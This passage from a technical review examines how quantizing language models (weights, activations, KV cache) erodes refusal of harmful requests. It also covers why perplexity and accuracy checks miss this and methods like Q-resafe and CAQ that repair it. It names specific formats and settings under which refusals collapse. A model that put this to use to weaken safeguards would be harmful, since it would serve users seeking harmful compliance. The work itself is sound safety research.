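|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None | 0.2% | 8.05 |
| 8-bit | OmniQuant | 33.5% | 9.85 |
| 8-bit | SmoothQuant | 41.9% | 9.56 |
| 4-bit | OmniQuant | 47.1% | 10.79 |
| 4-bit | SmoothQuant | 55.2% | 10.35 |

This is the most direct evidence that rounding activations can weaken refusal, but the 8-bit results are suspicious. Rounding errors should be more than 15 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4. But at one point in the network, SmoothQuant's errors had a standard deviation of 0.027 at 8 bits and 0.035 at 4 bits, so something other than rounding must have caused most of the 8-bit error. One possible cause is clamping, which removes about as much from an outlier at 8 bits as at 4. *Q-resafe*, which shares several authors with this study, also found 8-bit builds almost as unsafe as 4-bit ones.

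Other 8-bit results are milder. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, builds in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, scored within about a point of the originals on MultiJail's English prompts. SmoothQuant changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on several bias tests by less than half a point, but it made Gemma-7B unusable. An 8-bit build is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, but a jump to 40% compliance would be a good reason to check the conversion for faults.

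Zhang, Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of ten chat models. As they increased the noise, compliance with harmful requests rose to a peak, then fell once the replies became gibberish. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance rose from 1.3% to 56.7%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

Compliance rose in all ten models, whereas Kaya's random changes to weights did not shift it consistently in either direction. Part of this difference comes from the design of the activation-noise study. Eight of the ten original models complied with fewer than 2% of requests, so they had almost no room to become safer, and the researchers reported the noise level that produced the most compliance in each model. But compliance also rose in the two models that did have room to improve, from 35% to 73% in Mistral-7B and from 22% to 88% in Zephyr-7B. Activation noise may therefore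 increase compliance more consistently than weight noise does.

Noise in the first four to seven layers caused most of the damage, while noise confined to later layers had little effect. An error in an early layer passes through every later layer, so this result doesn't show that the early layers determine whether the model refuses. With noise added to those early layers during safety training, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance under noise was 0.2%, compared with 61.8% after the same training without noise. This remedy requires retraining the model, which an app developer with a finished model may be unable to do.

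### Rounding the attention cache

For each earlier token, a model stores a *key*, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a *value*, which holds the information it passes on. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the conversation, and rounding them saves memory. The runtime controls the cache, so changing a cache setting can change how the same model file behaves.

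In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They tested eleven chat models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts that covered harmful requests, harmless requests and instruction-following. They used greedy decoding, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled the replies. Their main measure is *conditional flip*, the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

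conditional flip = requests refused before and answered after / requests refused before

This measure leaves out changes in the other direction, so the table also shows the overall refusal rates on AdvBench. The last column shows the perplexity with the rounded cache divided by the original perplexity.

| Model | Cache bits | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Conditional flip | Perplexity ratio |
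|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4 | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.19 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 96.9% | 55.8% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 91.9% | 74.6% | 20.1% | 1.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% | 1.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 6,900 |

The paper's best-known result is that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. However, the model lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so it refused only six fewer requests out of 520, which is weak evidence that it became less safe overall. At 3 bits, it lost 17.1% of its original refusals, but its overall refusal rate was slightly higher than the original model's.

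By contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate collapsed along with the rest of its performance. In another test, WildGuard classified 97.2% of its responses to harmless prompts as refusals, up from 4.8%, so the model could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence of a selective loss of refusals, since its refusal rate fell by 17 points at 3 bits while its perplexity rose by a quarter. At 8 bits, none of the eleven models lost more than 3.2% of its refusals on AdvBench. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Mixtral-8x7B lost 10.0% and Mistral-7B lost 6.1%, but new refusals offset many of these losses, and no model's overall refusal rate fell by more than two points.

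Longer conversations did not clearly make the losses worse. The researchers put 512 to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before harmful requests and found no steady increase in conditional flips in the two models they tested.

The researchers mostly simulated the rounding, but they also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used server program, with 100 AdvBench prompts. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99. With the FP8 format e5m2, it complied with 30 of those 99, a conditional flip rate of 30.3%. The overall refusal rate fell from 99% to 69%, so new refusals did not offset the loss. The format is coarse for 8 bits because it uses most of them for range. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. With e4m3, a finer FP8 format, seven refusals flipped. Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models, so others might lose less.

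### Choosing a fix with a few prompts

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also developed a diagnostic to find out why a model's refusals break and which fix to try. It takes about 35 minutes on a GPU:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, and find the layer where this flips the most refusals.
2. Count the layers in which rounding alone flips more than 10% or 20% of refusals.
3. In the worst layer, compare the flips from one shared scale with those from a separate scale for each channel.
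4. Use the results to choose which layers to keep at 16 bits, or whether to use finer scales.

Only the third step can use as few as 20 prompts, while the first needs at least 50. The third step produces a score called *per-channel reduction*:

per-channel reduction = 1 − flips with separate scales / flips with one shared scale

If a shared scale flips ten refusals and separate scales flip one, the number of flips falls by 90%. The researchers use this percentage and the layer count to distinguish three failure modes.

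In the *outlier-crushes-safety* pattern, refusal depends on channels with small values, and an outlier in another channel makes the shared quantization grid too coarse to represent those values accurately. If the small channels have a range of 0.8 and the outlier channel has a range of 20, using separate scales cuts the squared rounding error in the small channels by 1 − (0.8/20)², or 99.8%. Gemma-2-9B fits this pattern, with a per-channel reduction of 100%.

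In *outlier-as-safety*, refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. The shared scale already fits those channels, so separate scales barely help. The same calculation gives a reduction of only 19% when the range is 18 instead of 0.8. The recommended fix is to keep the worst layers at 16 bits.

In *multi-layer dilution*, damage builds up across many layers, so repairing any single layer has little effect. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone.

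The fixes prevented 52% to 98% of the flips in the eight models that had lost a meaningful number of refusals. For Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut the conditional flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Most of the other models needed only a separate scale for every 64 channels, which used about 3% more memory. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model and the closest to phone size, needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which used 47% more memory.

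The explanation has less support than the fixes. The researchers' threshold for outlier-as-safety was a per-channel reduction below 30%, and the lowest score among the eleven models was 50%. They also claim that the activations behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than activations in general, but they based this figure on an assumption about how weak the refusal signal is, not on a measurement. When they tried the diagnostic on a new model, OLMo-2-7B, 20 prompts produced no flips, but with 63 prompts it identified a fix that worked.

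In a companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute the differences between models to their post-training rather than their architecture. That fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the type of safety training changes where refusal is strongest in the network. A developer who fine-tunes a model may therefore need to repeat the diagnostic.

### Which of these settings do phones use?

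| Setting | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| Activations left at 16 or 32 bits | Default in Google's LiteRT-LM exporter; usual in MLX |
| 8-bit activations, dynamic scales | PyTorch's Gemma build for ExecuTorch; some llama.cpp processor routines |
| 8- or 16-bit activations, static scales | Phone NPUs; Google's mobile format for Gemma |
| 4-bit activations | Mainly research on data-centre GPUs |
| FP8 cache | Server programs such as vLLM |
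| 2- to 4-bit cache | Research, and an option in some runtimes |

The W4A4 and FP8-cache results are therefore weak evidence about a typical phone build. Even on servers, cache quantization may be less common than the conference abstract of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* suggests by calling it a "production default". In the paper's own vLLM test, the setting labelled "auto" kept the cache at 16 bits, and llama.cpp does the same unless the user chooses another format.

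Static 8-bit activations matter more for phones, but the available NPU studies did not measure whether models refused harmful requests. *Quant.npu* tested four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on a Qualcomm phone chip for accuracy, perplexity and speed. *SmartBench* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese phone assistants, ran 4-bit versions of BlueLM-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on the NPU of a vivo phone and scored how well they performed assistant tasks, using 50 questions per task.

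## Can accuracy and perplexity checks detect a loss of refusal?

Accuracy and perplexity checks detect a loss of refusal only when the build has also become worse at ordinary tasks. A build can keep its scores while answering requests that the original model refused. The standard tests contain few or no requests that a model should decline, and neither does most calibration text. Kadadekar's audit of 51 builds reported nine with stable quality and much lower refusal rates, but measurement problems make four of the nine doubtful and leave the cause of the other five uncertain.

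### What the standard tools check

For GGUF files, the usual check is a tool that comes with llama.cpp. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, contributors normally run it on Wikitext-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. The tool takes the probability *p* that the model gives to each of the *N* tokens in the text and computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Contributors mainly compare base models this way, which have had no chat training. These models have no trained-in refusals to lose, so a good score on one doesn't show whether a quantization format preserves refusal.

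The tool can also compare a build with its original token by token. It reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and how often both models rank the same token first. These measures pick up changes that perplexity averages away, as the results for Llama 3 8B illustrate:

| Build | Increase in perplexity | Positions where the top token changed |
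|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| Q6_K | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Q2_K | 56% | 28.9% |

In the Q4_K_M build, the typical change in the correct token's probability was close to zero. But at one position in a thousand, that probability fell by 56 percentage points or more. A fall like that at the start of a reply to a harmful request could turn a refusal into compliance, with almost no effect on the average.

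Perplexity can miss a loss of refusal even when the test text includes harmful requests. Suppose the text has 300,000 tokens, including the first token of 100 refusals, and quantization cuts the probability of each of those 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. The model would lose nearly all of these refusals, but perplexity would rise by only 100 × ln 9 / 300,000, or 0.07%, which is about the statistical uncertainty llama.cpp reports when it compares Q4_K_M with the original model.

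The documentation sets no pass mark for any of these measures, and the tool doesn't accept other metrics. However, a developer could run it on a text made up only of harmful requests followed by the original model's refusals, and the score would then reflect how well the quantized build still predicts those refusals. Qwen's guide to making GGUF files doesn't include this step. It recommends calibration text that represents the model's intended use, then describes evaluating the model by perplexity.

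OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models on its hardware, has a quantization function that could include a refusal test. According to OpenVINO's *nncf*, the developer supplies a validation function that returns a score, and the software tries to quantize the model without lowering that score by more than a set amount, 0.01 by default. The sample code in *Quantizing with Accuracy Control* scores an image classifier's accuracy, but developers can use any score where higher means better.

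A developer could therefore use the share of harmful requests that the model refuses as the score, and the default limit would allow it to fall by one percentage point. A build that refused everything would pass, so the score would also have to reward answering harmless requests. A bigger limitation for chat models is that this function quantizes activations as well as weights, while OpenVINO's separate function for compressing weights, which offers the 4-bit formats, takes no validation function.

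| Tool | What it measures | Pass mark | Accepts a refusal score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's perplexity tool | Perplexity and divergence | None | No, but the user chooses the text |
| OpenVINO, quantization with accuracy control | Any score the user supplies | A drop of at most 0.01 by default | Yes |
| OpenVINO, weight compression | Nothing after compression | None | No |

### What calibration leaves out

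A quantizer that uses calibration data tries to keep each layer's output close to the original's. OpenVINO describes one of its options, scale estimation, as minimising the L2 error between the original and compressed layers. For a layer with weights *W* and rounded weights *Ŵ*, a typical objective of this kind is

minimise Σ ‖Ŵxₜ − Wxₜ‖²

where *xₜ* is the layer's input at token *t* and the sum covers every token in the calibration text. If *E* is the rounding error *Ŵ* − *W*, the same sum can be written as

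trace(E H Eᵀ), with H = Σ xₜxₜᵀ

The calibration text affects the objective only through the matrix *H*, which records how strong each input to the layer is and which inputs rise and fall together. If an input is zero throughout that text, its row and column in *H* are zero, so errors of any size in the weights that multiply it don't change the objective.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs. On calibration text the inputs are 1 and 0, while on a harmful request they are 1 and 2. The quantizer must choose between two ways of rounding the weights:

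| | Error in first weight | Error in second weight | Squared error on calibration text | Squared error on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 |
| Rounding B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.0169 |

The quantizer chooses B, which is better on the calibration text but has nearly five times the error on the harmful request.

Real models are less extreme because harmful requests consist mostly of ordinary words, and many of the inputs these requests activate are also active on ordinary text. Calibration on Wikipedia articles or harmless chats therefore gives refusal some incidental protection, which may partly explain why so many 4-bit builds still refuse.

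The objective has no term for whether the model refuses either, so it penalizes an error that pushes the reply towards compliance as much as an equally large error that pushes it towards refusal. Adding harmful requests to the calibration text would make the quantizer preserve the activations they produce, but a few examples would have little weight. One request among OpenVINO's default of 128 samples would contribute less than 1% of the sum if all samples were about equally long and produced inputs of similar size.

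### Kadadekar's test of 51 builds

Many developers would test quality first and look at safety only if something seemed wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tests whether that order is safe. Kadadekar compared 51 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty builds use llama.cpp's GGUF formats, five were made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. One GGUF build of each model serves as its baseline, which leaves 45 builds to compare with the baselines. The baseline is 16-bit for the four smaller models but 8-bit for the two largest.

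Each build received 735 prompts that tested quality on tasks including summarisation, coding, creative writing and exam questions. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text, while ROUGE-L measures how many words appear in the same order in both. Another 468 prompts tested safety, but only 220 of these tested refusal, using direct harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. The other 248 tested truthfulness and social bias.

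Kadadekar calls a build *hidden-danger* if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition. Another build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, was "near-hidden-danger" because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points and its refusal rate by 11.4.

The table also includes refusal rates from a judge model. Banterhearts' *Alignment Robustness Under Quantization* (2026), the technical report on the same builds, lists these rates separately. The published classification uses the keyword detector.

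| Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, keyword detector | Change in refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | Not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
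| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | Not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

The refusal rate, measured by the keyword detector, fell by at least 12 percentage points in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A quality test with a 2-point limit would have stopped four of them and passed the other seven. The four were all made from the Qwen models and lost too much quality to count as hidden-danger. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, BERTScore fell by about 13 points with either quantizer.

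Kadadekar also sorted the builds by format and rejected some after checking all the safety measures:

| Format | Builds compared | Hidden-danger | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 near | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
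| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The last column gives the size of each change but not its direction, so a figure there may be an increase in refusals rather than a loss. The 8.2 points for Q3_K_S, for example, match the change in phi-2, which refused more often in that format. The two documents also disagree in places. Banterhearts gives 9.1 points for Q2_K rather than 16.4.

Based on these results, Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format to consider, and still recommends reviewing each model. But the only model rejected at Q4_K_M is phi-2, whose truthfulness score *rose* by 11 points on a 50-question test. Banterhearts estimates that a test this small can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. The rejection is therefore a poor reason to prefer Q5_K_M to Q4_K_M.

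### How well do the nine cases hold up?

The judge's labels support the result for five of the nine builds. They don't support it for the two GGUF builds, whose refusal rates fell by less than 4 points under those labels. The result for the two Mistral builds is uncertain because the keyword detector works badly on Mistral. It found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline's replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. A change in Mistral's wording could therefore look to the detector like a large change in how often it refuses.

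The same four builds have the smallest losses, between 12 and 16 points. A loss of 12.3 points is 27 of the 220 prompts. Banterhearts estimates that the test can reliably detect only differences of 18.3 points or more. A paired test such as McNemar's would be more sensitive, since every build answered the same prompts, but neither document reports one.

Kadadekar checked the judge, Gemma 3 12B, by having Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 of the same replies. The two models agreed on 89.9% of all labels, 91.1% for direct harmful requests and 86.1% for jailbreak prompts. Claude was usually stricter when a reply gave harmful content after a disclaimer. This agreement makes it less likely that the large losses of refusal come from one judge's labelling errors, but both judges could make the same errors, and no human labelled any replies.

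*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* also reports that none of the ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger builds changed category under the second judge. This is hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures, in which the two GGUF builds never reached the 10-point threshold. Most likely, the categories still depended on the keyword detector, so replacing the judge could not have changed them.

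In the five remaining builds, as in Llama-3.2-3B, the switch from Ollama to Transformers may account for part of the loss of refusal. The quality scores are another reason to suspect the switch. In Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L rose by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ. Rounding a model's weights would not normally improve its summaries and answers this much, and two different quantizers would be unlikely to improve them by nearly the same amount. A difference in the prompt template or the length of replies could more easily produce such gains.

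Banterhearts offers another explanation, that a model that stops refusing writes longer, more fluent replies to harmful prompts, which score higher on text-quality measures. But Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks, where there was little to refuse. If switching from Ollama to Transformers raised the scores, it could also have hidden a real loss of quality. "Quality stable, refusal down" might then describe the effect of that switch better than the effect of AWQ or GPTQ.

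The cause matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a build. Any of these five builds, run in the same set-up, would have refused much less than the original model and still passed a BERTScore check. This is good evidence that BERTScore can miss a loss of refusal. A coherence check might have helped in one case, because phi-2's GPTQ build lost 6.2 points on coherence while its BERTScore rose.

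Kadadekar's broader statistical argument adds little. Within each of six models, Kadadekar correlated every quality measure with every safety measure across the builds. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would be expected to split by chance. The result is consistent with quality being uninformative about safety, but it is weak evidence that the relationship really reverses between models.

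### A screening index that needs the same replies

Internal measurements had failed to identify the dangerous builds, so Kadadekar tried the wording of the refusals instead. A safety-trained model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* measures how far a build has moved away from its baseline's habits, using the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share whose opening appears only once, the overall variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal:

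index = Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in feature *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The weight *wᵢ* is larger for features that correlated more strongly with losing refusals. An index below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or above as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B has an index of 0.43, which puts it in the high-risk group. Its most common opening's share fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share of one-off openings rose by 40.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

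The index placed 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group, and none of the ten hidden-danger or near-hidden-danger builds was among them. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights from the other 44 gave the same outcome, but the features and cut-offs stayed fixed, so this check can't show how the index would perform on other models. Even if the ten builds were a random sample of dangerous ones, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

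A much simpler rule does as well on these builds. Testing only the AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K builds would also catch all ten and leave 22 of the 45 untested, and a developer could apply this rule from the file name alone. The rule is as closely fitted to Kadadekar's results as the index is, so it may fail elsewhere, but the comparison shows that catching all ten is weak evidence for the index.

The index also saves little work. To calculate it, a developer must run harmful prompts through both the baseline and the build and pick out the refusals, which already gives the refusal rate. Kadadekar reports that the raw change in refusal rate caught only eight of the ten builds. This is odd, because a fall of at least 10 points is part of the definition those builds had to meet. Ranking builds by their loss of refusal on the 220 prompts used for that definition would flag all ten before reaching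 the same number of low-risk builds. The comparison probably used a different set of prompts. For example, phi-2's GPTQ build loses 90 points in Banterhearts' analysis of refusal wording, compared with 55.5 in the main results.

Some of the index's features may also change just because there are fewer refusals. The keyword detector found only seven refusals among the 220 prompts in phi-2's GPTQ build, and the openings of so few refusals have little chance to repeat. A model that never refuses has no openings to measure. Kadadekar tried the index on published replies from two different models, Llama-2-7B, which had refused 79 of 100 prompts, and Vicuna-13B, which had refused none. The formula gave 0.0, which would normally mean low risk.

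Kadadekar treated that result as insufficient data, and the index isn't meant for comparing two different models. Still, a quantized build that had stopped refusing altogether could produce the same falsely reassuring result if the software did not handle that case separately. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* recommends testing refusal directly alongside quality and does not treat a low index as proof of safety. The index may be more useful as a warning that a keyword detector no longer recognises a build's refusals.

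### Equal scores can hide changed answers

As in Kaya's tests, an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues made this argument in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), which looked at changes in behaviour and divergence as well as accuracy. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how much an unchanged score can hide. Suppose a model and its quantized build each answer 60% of questions correctly. They might be right on exactly the same questions, or they might share only 20%, with the original alone right on another 40% and the build alone right on the remaining 40%. In general, if both have accuracy *a*, the share that both answer correctly lies between

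max(0, 2a − 1) and a

The same limits apply to refusal rates. If the original model and the quantized build both refuse 95% of a set of harmful requests, the build may have stopped refusing up to 5% of the set and started refusing an equal number that the original answered.

Rababah and colleagues looked for such changes in GGUF builds of four models. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande, a test with two choices per question, both before quantization and in a 6-bit build. It answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly both times, so about 45% switched between right and wrong. Two independent sets of random guesses would differ on about half the questions, and a score of 52% is itself close to guessing. The example therefore mostly reflects a model without firm answers, as the decision-margin account would predict.

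Rababah and colleagues may also have scored the original models in a different set-up from the quantized builds, in which case some of the changed answers would not be due to quantization. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, dropped from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, then barely changed down to 3 bits. Its perplexity on Wikitext-2 rose by 26% at 8 bits, compared with 0.04% in llama.cpp's measurements for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Rounding is unlikely to explain such a sudden loss at 8 bits, the mildest setting.

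The reported "flip rate" of 31.8% is too high even by the paper's own data. It counts every ARC question as a flip except the 68.2% that Mistral-7B answered correctly both before and after quantization, so it includes questions that both versions got wrong. The original model scored 80.8% and the quantized model 71.0%, so only the original was right on 12.6% of questions and only the quantized model was right on 2.8%. Answers therefore changed between right and wrong on 15.4% of questions.

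Hua and colleagues' social-bias tests, described earlier, are stronger evidence that averages hide changes. Automatic scores can also understate a general decline. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a study of quantized models by Marchisio and colleagues (2024) in which automatic tests in Japanese showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human evaluators found a 16.0% drop on realistic prompts.

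A developer can find changed answers by comparing the original and quantized models question by question, but this would not reveal a loss of refusal unless the test included requests that the model should refuse. The two models could give the same answers to science and common-sense questions but respond differently to a request for a phishing email.

### What perplexity does catch

Perplexity checks are good at detecting broken builds. In llama.cpp's measurements, the perplexity of Llama 3 8B rises from about 6 at 16 bits to about 60 in IQ1_S, the most heavily compressed format listed. That increase is enough to reject the build without a refusal test. A perplexity check would also have revealed Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse under cache quantization, but Yi-1.5-9B's loss of refusals would have been less obvious from perplexity.

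Accuracy and perplexity checks are worth running first, even when refusal is the main concern. They are quick to run, and a refusal rate means little if the quantized model produces gibberish.

Perplexity is a poor guide to which abilities have suffered when a build is degraded but not broken. Singh and colleagues tested this on 27 sets of GGUF builds, from 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use them in sentences. The 2-bit build of Granite-4.0-H-1B no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word, but it still wrote a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

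Perplexity generally rose with the damage, but similar rises accompanied very different losses. One 2-bit build lost 43.6% of the definitions it had previously got right when perplexity rose by 47.6%, while another lost only 3.6% with a rise of 44.7%. Builds of the same model from two providers, Ollama and Unsloth, also gave different results. At Q4_K_M, all the models with at least a billion parameters kept their definitions.

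Singh and colleagues show that two builds can have almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text but differ greatly in a specific ability. They did not test refusal, so their results can't show how often it disappears at a given perplexity.

A stricter limit on perplexity wouldn't make it a reliable check for loss of refusal. Kaya's half-size rounding error raised perplexity by only about 0.5% in Llama-3.2-3B but still changed how often the model complied with jailbreak prompts. A limit low enough to reject that build would also reject Llama 3 8B in Q4_K_M, whose perplexity is 2.8% above the original's, even if its chat version still refused what it should.

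## Can refusal be protected during conversion or repaired after it?

Several methods make quantized models refuse more harmful requests, but most of the evidence comes from models that had lost refusals through fine-tuning rather than quantization. The best-supported fix for a 4-bit build that refuses too few harmful requests is still to use an 8-bit build, if the device has enough memory.

An app could instead leave the model unchanged and screen its replies with a second model. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence for edge hardware, notes that quantized models on such hardware typically run without auxiliary safety models or server-side monitoring. In that case, the chat model itself has to refuse harmful requests.

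### Q-resafe: training the build to match its original

Chen and colleagues, who had found that every quantizer they tested weakened refusal, designed Q-resafe to repair a build after quantization. The original model acts as the teacher:

1. Give each prompt to both the original and the build. Label the original's reply as the better one and the build's reply as the worse one.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight. The size of the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The highest-scoring weights count as safety-critical.
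3. Train on the pairs, changing only the safety-critical weights, and round the changes to the build's own format. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here *p* is the model's probability of giving a reply during training, *p₀* is that probability before the repair, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely relative to the build's.

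Q-resafe needs no human labelling because it automatically labels the original model's reply as better than the quantized model's, whatever the replies contain. If the original complied with a harmful request and the quantized model refused it, the training would reward complying. Q-resafe therefore trains the quantized model towards the original's behaviour, including its faults.

Chen and colleagues repaired a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat using harmless conversations from UltraChat and varied the share of weights that training could change. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness, scored from 1 to 10.

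| Weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The original model had an ASR of 0.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.65. The ASR is direct evidence about refusal because it comes from free-text replies to harmful instructions. The test was also demanding because the system prompt told the model always to execute users' instructions.

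Q-resafe's selection of safety-critical weights matters less than the method's description suggests, because the preference training does the repair and the selection saves time. The default setting updates 60% of the weights, and updating all of them gave slightly better results on both measures for less than an hour of extra computing. In another comparison, ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs reached the same attack success rate as Q-resafe (2.4%) but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2.

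The unrepaired rate of 42.2% is almost the same as that of the QLoRA build, which had been fine-tuned, so most of the damage in this test may not have come from rounding. A smaller test used three formats from the bitsandbytes library that only round the weights. Q-resafe cut ASR from 19.2% to 5.2% in an 8-bit build, and from 23.9% to 5.5% and from 35.2% to 6.0% in two 4-bit builds. These results are better evidence that Q-resafe can repair rounding damage, though no build got back to 0.3%.

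The repaired model scored higher than the original on MT-Bench, so the extra training probably improved its general chat skills as well. On AlpacaEval, another helpfulness test, the repaired model scored 69.7, compared with 63.9 for the QLoRA build and 71.4 for the original. Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and neither helpfulness test is designed to detect it.

### Contrastive Alignment Quantization: a different target for rounding

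Most quantizers try to reproduce the original's outputs without distinguishing refusals from anything else. Wee and colleagues changed that target for W4A4 builds. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the rotations and scales that prepare them for rounding. It compares the build's predictions with those of two reference models, the chat model and the pretrained model it came from:

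loss = KL(chat ‖ build) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ build)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ. The first term moves the build's predictions closer to the chat model's, using the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second moves them further from the pretrained model's, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most in chat training.

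Suppose a reply can begin only with "I can't" or "Sure", and that the chat model gives "I can't" a probability of 90% and the pretrained model 20%. With α at 0.75, the value that Wee and colleagues chose, three possible builds would score as follows:

| Build's probability of "I can't" | Distance from chat model | Distance from pretrained model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
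| 90% | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 97% | 0.05 | 2.31 | −1.68 |

The loss is lowest for the last build, which refuses more often than the chat model does. Wee and colleagues argue that a simpler version of the loss, with α at 1 and the whole vocabulary, is lowest when the build matches the chat model exactly, but in the example the 97% build would still have the lowest loss. CAQ could therefore cause over-refusal, which the researchers did not measure. The rotations and scales limit how far a build can overshoot, because without rounding they would leave the model's output unchanged.

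On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for OSTQuant, the best existing method, and 62.6% for the original model. Its perplexity was slightly higher than OSTQuant's (8.41 against 8.29), and its average accuracy on 11 general tasks was about the same. Preparing Llama-2-7B with CAQ took about 26 minutes on an A100, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower.

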